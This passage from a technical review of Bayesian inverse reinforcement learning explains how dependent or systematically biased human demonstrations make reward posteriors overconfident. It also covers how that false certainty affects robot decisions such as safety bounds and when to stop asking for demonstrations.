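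Most of the recorded actions were players standing still, so a model could score well by predicting little else. When Laidlaw and Dragan removed these idle actions, the Boltzmann model failed less badly, although the policy distribution and behaviour cloning still outperformed it. A policy distribution without any information about the reward seemed to rival the full model when idle actions were included, but did poorly without them. The full model's success therefore depended on information about the players' goal as well as on tracking their habits.

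Varying the concentration gives better evidence that people are consistent. With the transformer, a concentration of 0.2 predicted real players better than a concentration of 1 in every layout, which supports the assumption that a player tends to repeat the same action in the same state. But each prediction used only the earlier part of the same game, so the results provide little evidence about whether a player's quirks last until the next session, which matters most to an observer deciding whether to record that player again.

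Laidlaw and Dragan also trained robot partners for the game. In all three layouts, robots that had practised with policies from their distribution worked better with a simulated human than robots that had practised with the Boltzmann model. Surprisingly, letting the robot remember its partner's earlier actions made little difference. Laidlaw and Dragan suggest that robots with this memory may be hard to train. Another possibility is that the robots benefited from practising with varied partners, and hardly at all from working out their current partner's habits.

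### From predicting actions to inferring rewards

Laidlaw and Dragan knew the reward in every experiment and left reward inference to future work. They expected their model to help with it, because a model that predicts behaviour from a reward can be inverted to infer the reward from behaviour. They also argued that if the Boltzmann model can't explain behaviour when the reward is known, inferring the correct reward with it will be "impossible", but this is too strong. For a commuter with a settled route, the product likelihood favours the same reward as the correct likelihood but exaggerates how strongly the evidence supports it.

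The formula for the policy distribution shows how much the observer could learn from one person. If the observer knows the policy π exactly, the odds between two rewards change by a factor of:

exp(α [V(π; R1) − V(π; R2)]) × Z(R2)/Z(R1)

Z(R) is the total weight of all policies under reward R, and dividing by it makes their probabilities add up to 1. Further demonstrations in the same setting can't change the factor, because they reveal only the policy. In the two-route example, the Z's are equal by symmetry. With alpha at 1 and the return counted over a single morning, the factor for a commuter who always takes A is 2.718. The table shows how quickly the factor approaches this limit as the commuter keeps taking A.

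| Dirichlet concentration | Odds for R1 after one A | Odds after ten A's | Odds once the observer knows the commuter always takes A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 2.72 to 1 | 2.72 to 1 | 2.72 to 1 |
| 0.2 | 2.03 to 1 | 2.62 to 1 | 2.72 to 1 |
| 1 | 1.39 to 1 | 2.30 to 1 | 2.72 to 1 |

With a higher concentration, more commuters alternate between the routes, so one A is weaker evidence of a policy that favours A. Later A's then add information because they help identify the policy.

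This limit depends heavily on what the return includes. A commuter who chooses a route permanently might consider all future mornings. With a discount factor of 0.9 per morning, the difference in return between the routes is then 10 instead of 1. If the concentration is close to zero, a single choice of A gives odds of e¹⁰, the same 22,000 to 1 that the product likelihood gives after ten choices of A. The model then implies that people almost never settle on the worse of two routes they will use for a long time. Replacing actions with policies stops repetition from inflating the odds, but the observer must still judge how carefully the person chose the policy.

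Later work does not seem to have tested the policy distribution on reward inference. *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality* (2024) outlines tests of a new model whose rationality parameter varies between states. The test of action prediction includes the policy distribution, but the test of inferring a person's goal from part of a trajectory compares the new model only with the ordinary Boltzmann model. The human data for the goal-inference test did not yet exist when the paper was written.

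### Repeated choices in surveys and panels

Researchers who study travel and public opinion often have data on many choices by each person, and they commonly treat the person as the unit of evidence. In *Estimating the perturbed utility route choice model with trip-level data*, Fosgerau, Nielsen and colleagues (2026) used simulated travellers to test what happens when each choice is treated as separate evidence instead. Like the settled commuter, each traveller drew one route from the true model's probabilities and repeated it on every trip. The total number of trips stayed at 10,000 while the number of travellers fell from 10,000 to 500.

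They estimated three weights in the cost of a route, including those for length and travel time, and computed standard errors in two ways. The naive method treats every trip as independent. The clustered method adds up the scores for each traveller's trips, then measures how much these totals vary between travellers. It therefore includes the covariances between trips by the same person, which the naive method leaves out. The table compares the results with the coverage that the design effect predicts when the correlation is 1.

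| Trips per traveller | Travellers | Predicted coverage of a naive 95% interval | Observed coverage, naive | Observed coverage, clustered by traveller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 95% | 95–96% | 95–96% |
| 2 | 5,000 | 83% | 80–83% | 93–95% |
| 5 | 2,000 | 62% | 62–64% | 94–95% |
| 10 | 1,000 | 46% | 45–49% | 93% |
| 20 | 500 | 34% | 31–34% | 93–94% |

The simple formula predicts the naive coverage well, even though the network offered many routes and the model had three weights. Repetition did not noticeably bias the estimates, because the travellers' habits were right on average. But the estimates varied about five times as much with 500 travellers as with 10,000. This method isn't Bayesian, but a reward posterior that treats trips as independent would be too narrow for the same reason.

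Fosgerau and colleagues recommend clustering whenever the data identify the traveller. Otherwise, the naive standard error is best read as a lower bound on the real uncertainty. The accuracy of clustering depends on the number of people, not the number of trips. With a single demonstrator, there are no differences between people to measure, and the formula divides by zero.

The same problem arises in conjoint surveys, where a respondent repeatedly chooses between two profiles, such as two political candidates, whose attributes the researcher has set at random. *Prominence Perceptions as a Heuristic in Contexts of Low Information* (2023) assumes that one answer does not influence the next, but recommends correcting the standard errors for correlation within each respondent. These positions are consistent because a lasting taste can correlate a person's answers even if no answer affects another.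 *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) simulates this by giving each respondent a taste of −0.45, 0 or 0.45.

Another common correction is the bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the data. *Multi-dimensional Bias in Modeling Multi-dimensional Preferences* (2026) resamples whole respondents, on the grounds that resampling single choices would violate the independence that the method requires. An observer with many demonstrators could do the same by resampling all of a person's demonstrations together. The correction may matter more for demonstrations than for surveys, because surveys assign attributes at random, which balances out a habit such as favouring the profile on the left. Moving the toll road from side to side would do the same for a driver's habit of favouring one side.

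Researchers can sometimes also use panel data, which follow the same people over time, to learn why a person repeats a choice. *Sufficient Statistics for Unobserved Heterogeneity in Structural Dynamic Logit Models* (Aguirregabiria, Gu and Luo, 2018) separates the effect of a past choice, such as a switching cost, from lasting differences between people. The method extends Chamberlain's earlier work and compares sequences of choices in which these differences cancel out.

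Suppose that changing route lowers a commuter's reward by w, and that the commuter also has a lasting preference, of unknown strength, for one route. The sequences A A B B and A B A B both start with A, end with B and contain two of each, so the preference affects their probabilities equally. But the first has one change of route and the second has three. If the shocks have the standard Gumbel distribution, A A B B is e^(2w) times as likely as A B A B, however strong the preference. An observer with enough such sequences can therefore estimate w without knowing anyone's preference. Aguirregabiria and colleagues proved that this still works for people who plan ahead, as long as the previous choice is the only part of the past that matters to them.

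The method works only if a person's choices vary. If a commuter takes route A on all ten mornings, those choices have only one possible order, so there is no other order to compare it with. The observer can't tell whether a commuter who has never taken route B has a strong preference for A or a strong reluctance to switch, however many mornings the record contains.

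## What if people err in the same direction every time?

If people err in the same direction every time, the posterior converges on a wrong reward, even if they make each choice independently. A settled habit misleads the observer because the observer counts one decision many times, although the probability assigned to each choice may be right on average. A systematic deviation, meaning a departure from optimal behaviour that recurs in the same direction, makes those probabilities wrong. Each new choice is real evidence of how the person behaves, but the observer mistakes it for evidence of what the person wants.

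### Independent choices with the wrong probabilities

Suppose R1 is true in the two-route example, so route A is better for the commuter, but the commuter overestimates its delays. They decide afresh each morning and take route B 70 percent of the time. To an observer who knew this policy, the mornings would be independent, and there would be no correlation to correct for.

Under the Boltzmann likelihood, the log odds for R2 rise by 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 on an average morning, so after n typical mornings the odds are exp(0.4n). After 25 mornings they are e¹⁰, or about 22,000 to 1, in favour of a reward the commuter does not have.

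If the observer considers a continuous range of rewards, the estimate of θ (the amount by which A's Q-value exceeds B's) approaches log(0.3/0.7), or about −0.85, although the true value is 1. The value −0.85 is a best-fitting wrong reward, the one that best predicts the behaviour under a mistaken model. After 1,000 mornings, the 95 percent interval runs from −0.98 to −0.71.

The width of that interval is correct in one sense, since another 1,000 mornings would give nearly the same estimate. The variance of each score and the curvature are both 0.21, so the sandwich covariance equals the ordinary posterior covariance, and the usual check for dependence would not detect a problem. The false rumour about roadworks was a milder case of the same failure, because it lowered everyone's chance of taking route A without making route B more popular than A.

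Estimating alpha slows the convergence but doesn't change its direction. With the exponential prior that Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis used, the odds for R2 take about 100 mornings instead of 25 to reach 22,000 to 1. Under R1, no value of alpha explains the choices better than a coin toss, and a long record with 70 percent B's rules that out.

### A bias that looks like a preference

An observer who allows for the possibility of bias should become much less certain. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the commuter has a bias that exactly mimics the other reward. A biased commuter with R1 chooses as an unbiased commuter with R2 would, and the reverse. Writing L1 and L2 for the ordinary product likelihoods under the two rewards, the correct likelihoods are:

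P(choices | R1) = 0.9 L1 + 0.1 L2

P(choices | R2) = 0.9 L2 + 0.1 L1

As the observer records more B's, L1 becomes negligible compared with L2, and the odds for R2 approach 0.9/0.1, or 9 to 1. The odds never exceed this limit, however many mornings the observer records. The table shows the odds for a commuter who takes route B 70 percent of the time.

| Mornings observed | Odds for R2, assuming no bias | With a 1% chance of bias | With a 10% chance of bias |
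|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7.4 to 1 | 6.9 to 1 | 4.1 to 1 |
| 10 | 55 to 1 | 35 to 1 | 7.7 to 1 |
| 25 | 22,000 to 1 | 99 to 1 | 9.0 to 1 |
| 100 | more than 10¹⁷ to 1 | 99 to 1 | 9.0 to 1 |

The choices are independent given both the reward and the bias, but not given the reward alone. Under R1, the chance of a B is 0.32 on the first morning and 0.67 after seven B's and three A's, because a commuter with that reward who has chosen B so often is probably biased. A possible bias therefore acts like any other hidden cause that lasts through the whole record, and the product likelihood leaves it out.

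Recording more people helps only if their biases are independent. Suppose everyone in the data has the same reward, and each commuter independently has a 10 percent chance of being biased. Two commuters who both usually take route B then give odds of up to 81 to 1. If there is instead a 10 percent chance that everyone has the bias, the odds can't exceed 9 to 1, however many commuters are recorded. The second case is more worrying because many of the biases that psychologists have documented are common to most people.

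One systematic error is the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how long a task will take. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming* (2019) gives the example of a graduate student who loses sleep over a deadline and then misses it. The student may have underestimated the work and wanted to finish earlier. An observer who assumes only random errors can't distinguish this from a student who overestimated the work and wanted to finish even later. Knowing that people usually underestimate would let the observer choose between these explanations, but the observer would have to learn that from something other than the student's behaviour.

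Exact mimicry is an extreme case. Many biases leave traces that no plausible reward would explain, such as a detour or a sudden change of plan. An observer who includes the bias in the model can use these traces, while one who assumes random errors has to treat them as noise.

### Donuts and detours

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) models people who make systematic errors. Its opening example is someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A model that treats this person's errors as random may predict their smoking very well and still be wrong about what they value.

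Their main example of a bias is hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward d days away counts for 1/(1 + kd) of its full value, where k measures how strongly the person discounts the future. If k is 1, a person prefers $100 now to $110 tomorrow, but prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days. When the thirtieth day arrives, they change their mind and take the $100.

A "Naive" agent doesn't foresee such changes of mind, while a "Sophisticated" one does. Evans and colleagues illustrate the difference with people walking to lunch. Alice sets off for a vegetarian cafe by the shortest path, which passes a donut store, and gives in to temptation and stops there when she gets close. Beth has similar preferences but knows she would give in, so she takes a longer path that avoids the store. Neither path makes sense for a person without the bias, whichever place they prefer.

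The observer's model has a prior over the person's utilities, beliefs, discount constant, noise level and type (Naive, Sophisticated or neither). For each combination of these, it multiplies the probabilities of the person's steps, as the 2007 likelihood does, and then averages over the biases.

In one test, the same person eats at the donut store on two days out of three and takes a longer route to the cafe on the other day. When the model allows for time inconsistency, it assigns a probability of 0.59 to the person preferring the cafe. When it doesn't, it infers a preference for donuts and attributes the cafe lunch to noise.

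A probability of 0.59 is close to even, so the richer model mainly shows that three lunches are weak evidence of what the person prefers. Evans and colleagues also showed the three episodes to 50 people, and 54 percent thought the person preferred the cafe. The margin of error is 7 points, so this does not establish that most people would agree. It does count against the simple rule that people most value what they choose most often, since few participants would have picked the cafe if they had followed that rule.

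Other participants saw a single episode and knew nothing else about the person. They explained the path by temptation less often than by an ordinary preference or a false belief, such as not knowing that a nearer donut store was open. The model ranked the same three kinds of explanation highest. Agreement with human judges tests accuracy only indirectly, because nobody knows the true preferences of a figure on a grid, and Evans and colleagues called for better standards.

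### A task left until the last day

Steinhardt and Evans, in a post on the AI Alignment Forum, applied the same approach to procrastination. In their example, Alice has nine days to do a tedious task, such as writing a paper. Working lowers her utility by 1, and afterwards she receives a reward R, less a small amount for each day she has waited. The observer knows the size of these losses and wants to learn R. If Alice were perfectly rational, she would work on the first day or never. Instead, she waits eight days and works on the ninth.

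The full set-up appears in *Modeling Agents with Probabilistic Programs*, an online textbook by Evans, Stuhlmüller, Salvatier and Filan that StampyAI includes in a public dataset. Eight values of R are equally likely at the start: 0.5 and the whole numbers from 2 to 8. Only at 0.5 is the task not worth doing. Each day of waiting lowers the reward by 0.1. Alpha has five possible values between 0.1 and 1,000, and half of the prior weight is on values of 100 or more. The "Optimal" model assumes that Alice makes random errors but has no bias. Bayes' theorem then gives:

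| What the observer has seen | Probability that the task isn't worth it to Alice | Average estimate of R |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.125 | 4.4 |
| 1 day of waiting | 0.39 | 3.2 |
| 2 days of waiting | 0.59 | 2.3 |
| 4 days of waiting | 0.87 | 1.1 |
| 6 days of waiting | 0.97 | 0.6 |
| 8 days of waiting | 0.993 | 0.5 |
| 8 days of waiting, then work | 0.10 | 4.8 |

The model counts each day of waiting as another decision that the task isn't worth the trouble. By the ninth morning, it gives only a 0.005 probability that Alice will do the task that day, although people commonly leave things until the last minute.

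When Alice does work, the observer, who had been nearly certain of the wrong answer, moves the estimate back to slightly above where it started. A reliable person would have finished the task on the first day if they valued it and would never have done it if they didn't. The only explanation left is that Alice acts almost at random, with alpha at 0.1 or 1. Random choices reveal little about R, so the posterior returns almost to the prior.

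The alternative "Possibly Discounting" model also allows Alice to be a Naive hyperbolic discounter, with k at 0, 0.5, 1, 2 or 4. Suppose that R is 4 and k is 2. On the first day, working now costs 1 and brings a reward tomorrow that feels like 4/3, for a net value of 0.33. Working tomorrow would feel like a cost of 1/3 and a reward of 3.9/5, for a net value of 0.45, so Alice plans to work tomorrow. She makes the same choice every day until the ninth, when she can no longer postpone the task. Working is then worth 3.2/3 − 1, or 0.07, slightly more than not working at all.

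This Alice's eight days of waiting all have the same cause, and none of them is a sign of indifference. The Possibly Discounting model never assigns a high probability to her not caring, and on the ninth morning it gives about a 0.2 probability that she will work. After she works, its estimate of R rises well above the prior mean, and its estimate of her noise level hardly changes.

Even with this model, the observer can't determine R precisely. If there is almost no noise, four of the 40 combinations of R and k reproduce Alice's behaviour exactly: R = 4 with k = 2, and R = 6, 7 or 8 with k = 4. The observer can be fairly sure that the task matters to her, but any estimate of how much it matters depends on how strongly she discounts the future.

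A surprising observation exposed the Optimal model's error, but an observer who stopped watching on the eighth day would have missed it, and some tasks rarely produce one. Steinhardt and Evans imagine a person who spends 99 days on boring work to reach an important goal on day 100. A model in which the person enjoys boring work predicts 99 percent of the days correctly. A model that includes the goal could do better, but small errors in how it represents the plan may bring its accuracy below 99 percent. The likelihood would then favour the first model, because it depends on how well a model predicts the person's actions, not on whether it explains them correctly.

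### When inference does worse than the prior

In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) measured the damage across many kinds of bias. They used simulated people because nobody can check an inferred reward against a real person's true one. Each bias changed one part of the Q-value calculation. For example, an optimistic person overestimates the chances of good outcomes, a myopic person looks only a few steps ahead, and a person with an illusion of control underestimates how random the world is.

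The main tests used 20 random decision problems, each with ten states and two actions. Three of the states could each carry one of four reward levels, which gave 64 candidate reward functions. The simulated person produced sequences of 3, 15 or 30 actions. Chan and colleagues computed the posterior exactly, so there was no approximation error.

They scored each posterior by its log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the true reward. Log loss tests overconfidence better than the accuracy of the posterior mean does, because it heavily penalizes a posterior that is confident and wrong. An observer who ignored the behaviour and kept a flat prior over the 64 rewards would score log 64, or 4.16.

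When the observer treated a biased person as a Boltzmann demonstrator with alpha set to 10, the log loss was sometimes worse than the prior's. The choice of model mattered far more than which bias the person had. An observer can score this badly even if it is usually right. Suppose the posterior gives the true reward a probability of 0.9 in 70 percent of cases and one in a million in the rest. The average log loss is then 4.22, which is worse than if the observer had learned nothing.

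The simulated people drew each action independently from a fixed policy, so the poor scores came from wrong action probabilities, not from persistent errors. Real people probably have both problems. However, Chan and colleagues fixed alpha at 10, and an observer who could lower it might have been less confident and scored better. The procrastination example suggests that lowering alpha would reduce the observer's confidence without revealing the right reward.

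In a grid with two rewards, a myopic person who looks at most four steps ahead heads for the nearer one, because the farther one is beyond their horizon. A Boltzmann observer mistakenly assumes that the person considered both, and so concludes that the nearer reward can't be much smaller than the farther one.

Roughly correct models of the bias did much better. In many cases, an observer who knew the type of bias but assumed the wrong strength still clearly beat the Boltzmann model. So did an observer who assumed the wrong kind of myopia, treating a person with a fixed horizon as one who discounts the future steeply, or the reverse. So a model of bias needn't be exact to be useful, though the observer in these tests already knew which family of biases to consider.

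When the observer had exactly the right model, bias could make the reward easier to infer. With 30 actions, every bias except one (a distorted view of gains and losses) had some setting that revealed the reward better than perfectly rational behaviour did. In a driving simulation with four candidate rewards, drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way whichever reward they had, so the log loss was 1.383, barely below the 1.386 of a flat prior. Drivers who planned only three steps ahead behaved differently depending on how much they valued speed, and the log loss fell to 0.690.

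### Small errors in the model of behaviour

These simulated biases were often strong, but even a nearly correct model of behaviour can lead to a badly wrong reward. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) proved this in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, and then gave conditions under which a nearly correct model does lead to a nearly correct reward. They studied the single reward with the highest likelihood instead of a posterior, but with a long record the posterior usually concentrates around that reward.

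Their negative result applies to tasks with a continuous range of actions, such as steering angles. For any assumed model and any set of recorded actions, they construct a demonstrator whose behaviour is as close to the model as one likes in every state and under every reward. The recorded actions are the ones this demonstrator is most likely to take, yet the squared error in the inferred reward is more than half the largest possible.

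The construction uses a reward far from the one the observer will infer and makes the demonstrator unusually likely to take the exact recorded actions under that reward alone. Each spike in probability covers such a narrow range of actions that it hardly changes the overall policy, yet it completely changes which reward best explains the record. Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice, and it is hard to think of a human bias that would favor exactly the actions that happened to be recorded.

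The reassuring result limits the average error:

average squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average divergence between the real and assumed policies

The divergence is the Kullback–Leibler divergence under the true reward, averaged over the states the person visits. The number c is a minimum curvature. The log-probability of every action, as a function of the reward parameters, must curve downwards at least this sharply everywhere, for both the real and the assumed policy. The theorem also requires a unique best-fitting reward.

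The curvature condition can fail in very simple tasks. Hong and colleagues describe a three-by-three grid in which going up is best if the reward parameter is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not in between. Seeing a person go up is then evidence for two separate ranges, so the log-probability can't have a single peak.

Where the bound does apply, it limits the error in the posterior's centre but does not prevent overconfidence. Suppose a slight bias makes the commuter with R1 take route A 70 percent of the time instead of 73.1. The estimate of θ then approaches 0.85 instead of 1, a small error. After 100 mornings, the 95 percent interval still includes the true value of 1. After 10,000, the interval runs from 0.80 to 0.89 and excludes it. With enough data, any bias that shifts the best-fitting reward at all makes the interval exclude the true value.

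Hong and colleagues found experimentally that smaller errors in the model were associated with smaller errors in the inferred reward. This held on grids, for simulated myopia and false beliefs about randomness. It also held in Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The unknown reward was the position of the pad, and the players either had false beliefs about the engines or were still learning the game.

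Hong and colleagues also recorded ten real players, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a network to imitate all ten, then gave the observer a series of models that mixed this human policy with a near-optimal one. The inferred position became more accurate as the model contained more of the human policy.

That is encouraging, but the last model in the series was the human policy itself, so its error was bound to be small. The test shows that the intermediate models didn't produce large errors. Pooling ten players into one policy also removed the lasting differences between them, so the test couldn't show how those differences would affect a posterior.

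### What the Boltzmann model tolerates

Skalse and Abate (2023) ask in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* which deviations from the Boltzmann model are harmless. They suppose that the observer finds a reward whose Boltzmann policy exactly matches the person's real policy, then check whether this reward leads to the same decisions as the true one. Their weaker standard requires the two rewards to have the same optimal policies, and their stricter one requires them to rank all policies in the same order.

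By the weaker standard, the Boltzmann model tolerates any deviation that leaves the best action the most probable one in every state. Equally good actions must be equally probable, and every action must have some chance of occurring, although Skalse and Abate expect that most algorithms could do without this last condition. A rumour that lowers the chance of route A from 73.1 to 60 percent is therefore harmless, because the observer still infers that A is the better route. The commuter who takes A only 30 percent of the time does not meet the standard, and neither does Alice when she puts off a task she should do at once.

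By the stricter standard, the Boltzmann model is robust only to a wrong value of alpha. That error multiplies all the inferred rewards by the same positive number, so their order doesn't change. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a longer treatment, restates both results.

| How the person differs from the observer's model | Same optimal policies guaranteed? | Same ranking of policies guaranteed? |
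|---|---|---|
| Different alpha | Yes | Yes |
| Other differences, but the best action is always the most probable | Yes | No |
| A worse action is the most probable in some state | No | No |
| Different discount factor | No | No |
| Different beliefs about what actions lead to | No | No |

Skalse and Abate found the result for the discount factor surprising, since researchers often choose its value somewhat arbitrarily. The result arises because potential shaping adds and subtracts reward in amounts that cancel for only one discount factor. An observer who assumes the wrong discount factor can't distinguish rewards that differ by shaping for that factor, but those rewards can have different optimal policies under the correct one.

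These tests require an exact match, so they don't distinguish a trivial error from a disastrous one. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) instead measured the distance between rewards and concluded that very mild misspecification can lead to very large errors. This seems to contradict the reassuring bound of Hong and colleagues.

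Much of the disagreement is about how to measure the distance between two rewards. Suppose route A is slightly better than route B, with θ at 0.1, so that a Boltzmann commuter takes it 52.5 percent of the time. A small bias that lowers this to 47.5 percent moves the estimate to −0.1. Hong and colleagues measure the error by subtracting one set of reward parameters from the other, which gives only 0.2 here, but the inferred reward ranks the two routes in the opposite order. Skalse and Abate point out that two rewards can have arbitrarily close parameters and still rank policies in opposite ways. Conversely, doubling a reward moves its parameters a long way without changing any decision.

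They also object that a unique best-fitting reward is rare in practice, and that Hong and colleagues never establish whether the curvature condition usually holds. Both objections are sound. The positive theorem covers only favourable cases, and the experiments give better evidence that small errors in the model of the human usually cause only small errors in the inferred reward.

Skalse and Abate's theorems assume that the observer knows the person's policy exactly, as if from unlimited data. The theorems can therefore identify biases that no amount of data would correct, but they do not show how quickly the posterior narrows around the wrong reward. They also do not address dependence between actions, because an observer who already knows the policy learns nothing more from another action.

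## When does an overconfident posterior lead to worse decisions?

An overconfident posterior leads to worse decisions when the decision depends on how uncertain the robot is. A robot that only has to pick a policy, and will learn nothing more about the reward, can ignore the posterior's width. The width matters when the robot weighs demonstrations against other evidence, limits the harm it could do, or decides whether to ask a question or accept a correction. Researchers have measured some of this damage, but the evidence for harm from dependent errors still comes from calculation. In the closest experiments, the robot's error came from a rationality parameter set too high, a crude approximation or missing features.

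### Choosing a policy once

Ramachandran and Amir proved the harmless case in 2007. The value of a fixed policy π in state s is a weighted sum of the rewards in all the states:

V(s, π; R) = w(s, π) · R

Each weight in w is the discounted number of visits to one state that someone following π from s can expect. The weights do not depend on the reward, so averaging over the posterior gives:

average of V(s, π; R) = w(s, π) · (average of R)

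The policy that is optimal for the posterior mean reward has the highest expected value from every starting state, and the lowest expected loss compared with the best policy for the true reward. Overconfidence that narrows the posterior without changing its mean does not change this policy.

The theorem is stated for every p-norm, a family of ways to combine the losses in different states into one number, but the proof covers only their sum. Suppose R1 and R2 are equally likely and the robot is judged by its largest loss in any state. In one state, action a loses 1 under R1 and action b loses 1.05 under R2. In another, action c loses 1 under R2 and action d loses 1.05 under R1. Actions a and c have the higher mean rewards, but choosing them gives a largest loss of 1 under either reward. Choosing b and c gives no loss under R1 and a largest loss of 1.05 under R2, for an average of 0.525.

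The argument also fails if the robot can still learn about the rewards. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) point out that an agent can replace a distribution over rewards with its mean only if it cannot learn more about them.

In practice, counting dependent choices as independent usually also shifts the posterior mean, because it gives the data too much weight relative to the prior. For example, the commuter chose route A once and repeated it for ten mornings. A robot can drive him by either route or put him on a train. His preferred route is worth 1 to him, the other 0, and the train 0.8. With the habit counted once, R1 has a probability of 0.731, so route A is worth 0.731 on average, less than the train. The product likelihood raises the probability to 0.99995, so the robot takes route A. Under the probability of 0.731, that choice is worth 0.07 less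 on average than the train.

Even a robot that plans cautiously may gain little from knowing the posterior's spread. On 100 random grids, Bajgar and colleagues (2026) compared policies that maximized the average return over the posterior with cautious policies that maximized the average over its worst tenth. They scaled returns so that a random policy scored 0 and the best policy for the true reward scored 100. With ValueWalk's accurate posterior, the cautious policies had a worst-tenth average of 62.1, compared with 59.9 for the others, a difference within the margin of error.

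### Combining evidence

A posterior that is merely too narrow can reverse a conclusion when the observer combines it with other evidence. Suppose that one commuter takes route A on ten mornings out of habit, and that three others with the same reward independently take route B once each. The product likelihood adds 10 to the log odds for R1 and subtracts 3, which gives e⁷, or about 1,100 to 1 for R1. If the habit counts as one choice, the log odds are 1 − 3 = −2, or about 7 to 1 for R2. The ten repeated choices can also override a strong prior. If the observer starts with odds of 20 to 1 for R2, counting each choice separately again gives about 1,100 to 1 for R1.

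With a continuous reward parameter, adding a source of evidence can make an estimate less accurate if the source's stated variance is too small. Suppose an observer has two independent estimates of how much a driver dislikes tolls. Both have a stated variance of 1, but the first comes from grouped actions with a design effect of 5.9, so its real variance is 5.9. The observer therefore weights them equally, and the average has a variance of (5.9 + 1)/4, or 1.7. Discarding the first estimate would have given a variance of 1, and the correct weights would have given 0.86.

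Brown and Niekum (2017) encountered this problem in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They found that the likelihood could be sensitive to demonstrations in which some state-action pairs occurred much more often than others, so they removed duplicate pairs. This is exactly right for a commuter with a settled habit, since ten A's become one. But if the commuter chooses afresh each morning and takes A seven times and B three times, removing duplicates leaves one A and one B, which favour neither reward. Brown and Niekum did not report how much the duplicates had affected the robot's decisions.

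### Safety bounds

Brown and Niekum mainly wanted a robot to be able to estimate how badly its policy might do before anyone relies on it. For a policy π and a candidate reward R, the loss is the value of the best policy for R minus the value of π, both measured under R. The robot draws many rewards from the posterior, computes its policy's loss under each, and takes the 95th percentile of these losses. This is the value at risk, a measure borrowed from finance. According to the posterior, there is a 95 percent chance that the true loss is no larger than this.

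Since the robot has a limited number of samples, it uses a slightly higher loss than the sample percentile. With the 495 samples that the paper's settings imply, it uses the 478th smallest loss instead of the 471st. This adjustment covers only sampling error, so if the posterior is wrong, drawing more samples gives a more precise estimate of the wrong percentile.

In the habitual commuter example, a robot that plans to take route A loses nothing if R1 is true and 1 if R2 is true. After the commuter takes A ten times, the correct probability of R2 is 0.269, so the value at risk is 1. The product likelihood gives R2 a probability of 0.00005, which reduces the value at risk to 0.

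Brown and Niekum tested the bound on 200 random nine-by-nine grids with optimal demonstrations, and it did well. Its average over the grids fell from 0.94 after one demonstration to 0.13 after nine, and it was at least as high as the true loss in 98 percent of trials. An earlier theoretical bound would have needed 23,146 demonstrations to guarantee the same 0.94.

In a driving simulation with one demonstration of safe driving, the new bound ranked three policies correctly, and the policy that deliberately hit other cars came last. A worst-case bound based only on how often the car was in each kind of situation ranked that policy as safer than one that never crashed.

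The bound did fail when the robot's model assumed the demonstrator was much more reliable than it was. Brown and Niekum simulated a demonstrator who took a random action 20 percent of the time, then varied the assumed rationality parameter. Values above 1 and up to 10 gave accurate bounds. At 50, the bound was often below the true loss, although earlier researchers had used values from 25 to 500 for expert demonstrations.

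Here false certainty caused a measured harm, and ignoring dependence could plausibly cause the same harm. In the two-route example, an observer who rightly sets alpha to 5 but counts one choice ten times ends up with the posterior of someone who set it to 50. But the simulated demonstrator made independent errors, and Brown and Niekum had removed the duplicates, so their results don't show how the bound behaves when a person repeats a mistake.

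### Asking for more demonstrations

A robot can use the same calculation to choose which demonstrations to request. In *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Brown, Cui and Niekum, 2019), the robot computes the value at risk for each state it might start from. It requests a demonstration in the state with the highest value at risk, updates the posterior and repeats until the highest value at risk is below a chosen threshold.

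Their example is a robot that has seen someone put a vase in the middle of a table. The person may want it in the centre, anywhere on the table, or above a particular cup. The robot can find out which by rearranging the objects and asking again. In simulations of this task, the robot's upper bound on its worst placement error stayed above the actual value, and risk-based questions reduced the error faster than random ones. In grids where only a few starting states were informative, random questions took 3.45 times as many demonstrations as risk-based ones to bring the worst loss below 0.01.

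Asking about a new state each time keeps the robot from counting the same junction repeatedly. But a person's mistaken belief about a bridge affects their answers at many junctions. After a few such answers, an overconfident robot sees little risk at the remaining junctions and has no reason to ask about them.

*Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Trinh, Chen and Brown, 2022) is mainly about the stopping rule. The robot measures its loss as a share of what a random policy would lose. It judges its demonstrations sufficient when the posterior gives at least a 95 percent probability that this share is below a threshold, such as 0.3. The rule also adjusts for the limited number of samples.

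Suppose a robot follows such a rule and watches the commuter in the two-route example until it is 95 percent sure which route is better for him. Under the product likelihood with alpha at 1, it stops when one route leads by three choices, which gives odds of 20 to 1. The table shows how dependence affects the rule if the commuter repeats the previous morning's route with some probability and otherwise chooses afresh.

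| Probability of repeating | Average mornings before the robot stops | How often it settles on the wrong route |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.9 | 5% |
| 0.5 | 4.4 | 19% |
| 0.8 | 3.5 | 25% |
| 1 | 3.0 | 27% |

The more often the commuter repeats his route, the sooner the robot stops observing him and the more often it is wrong. The false certainty causes lasting harm in this case because the robot never sees the later mornings when he might have changed route.

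Trinh and colleagues nearly raise this objection when they criticize a simpler rule, under which the robot stops once its policy has stayed the same for several demonstrations. They note that the demonstrations may only have conveyed very similar information. Their own likelihood counts similar demonstrations as separate evidence, so it can have the same weakness.

They did test redundant demonstrations, together with others that were uninformative for different reasons, and found that the robot kept asking questions. This result offers only limited reassurance about overconfidence. In a task with several unknown weights, repeating one choice leaves the robot uncertain about every comparison the choice doesn't involve, so it still has questions to ask. The demonstrations were also optimal, so any false certainty about the repeated choice would have favored the correct option.

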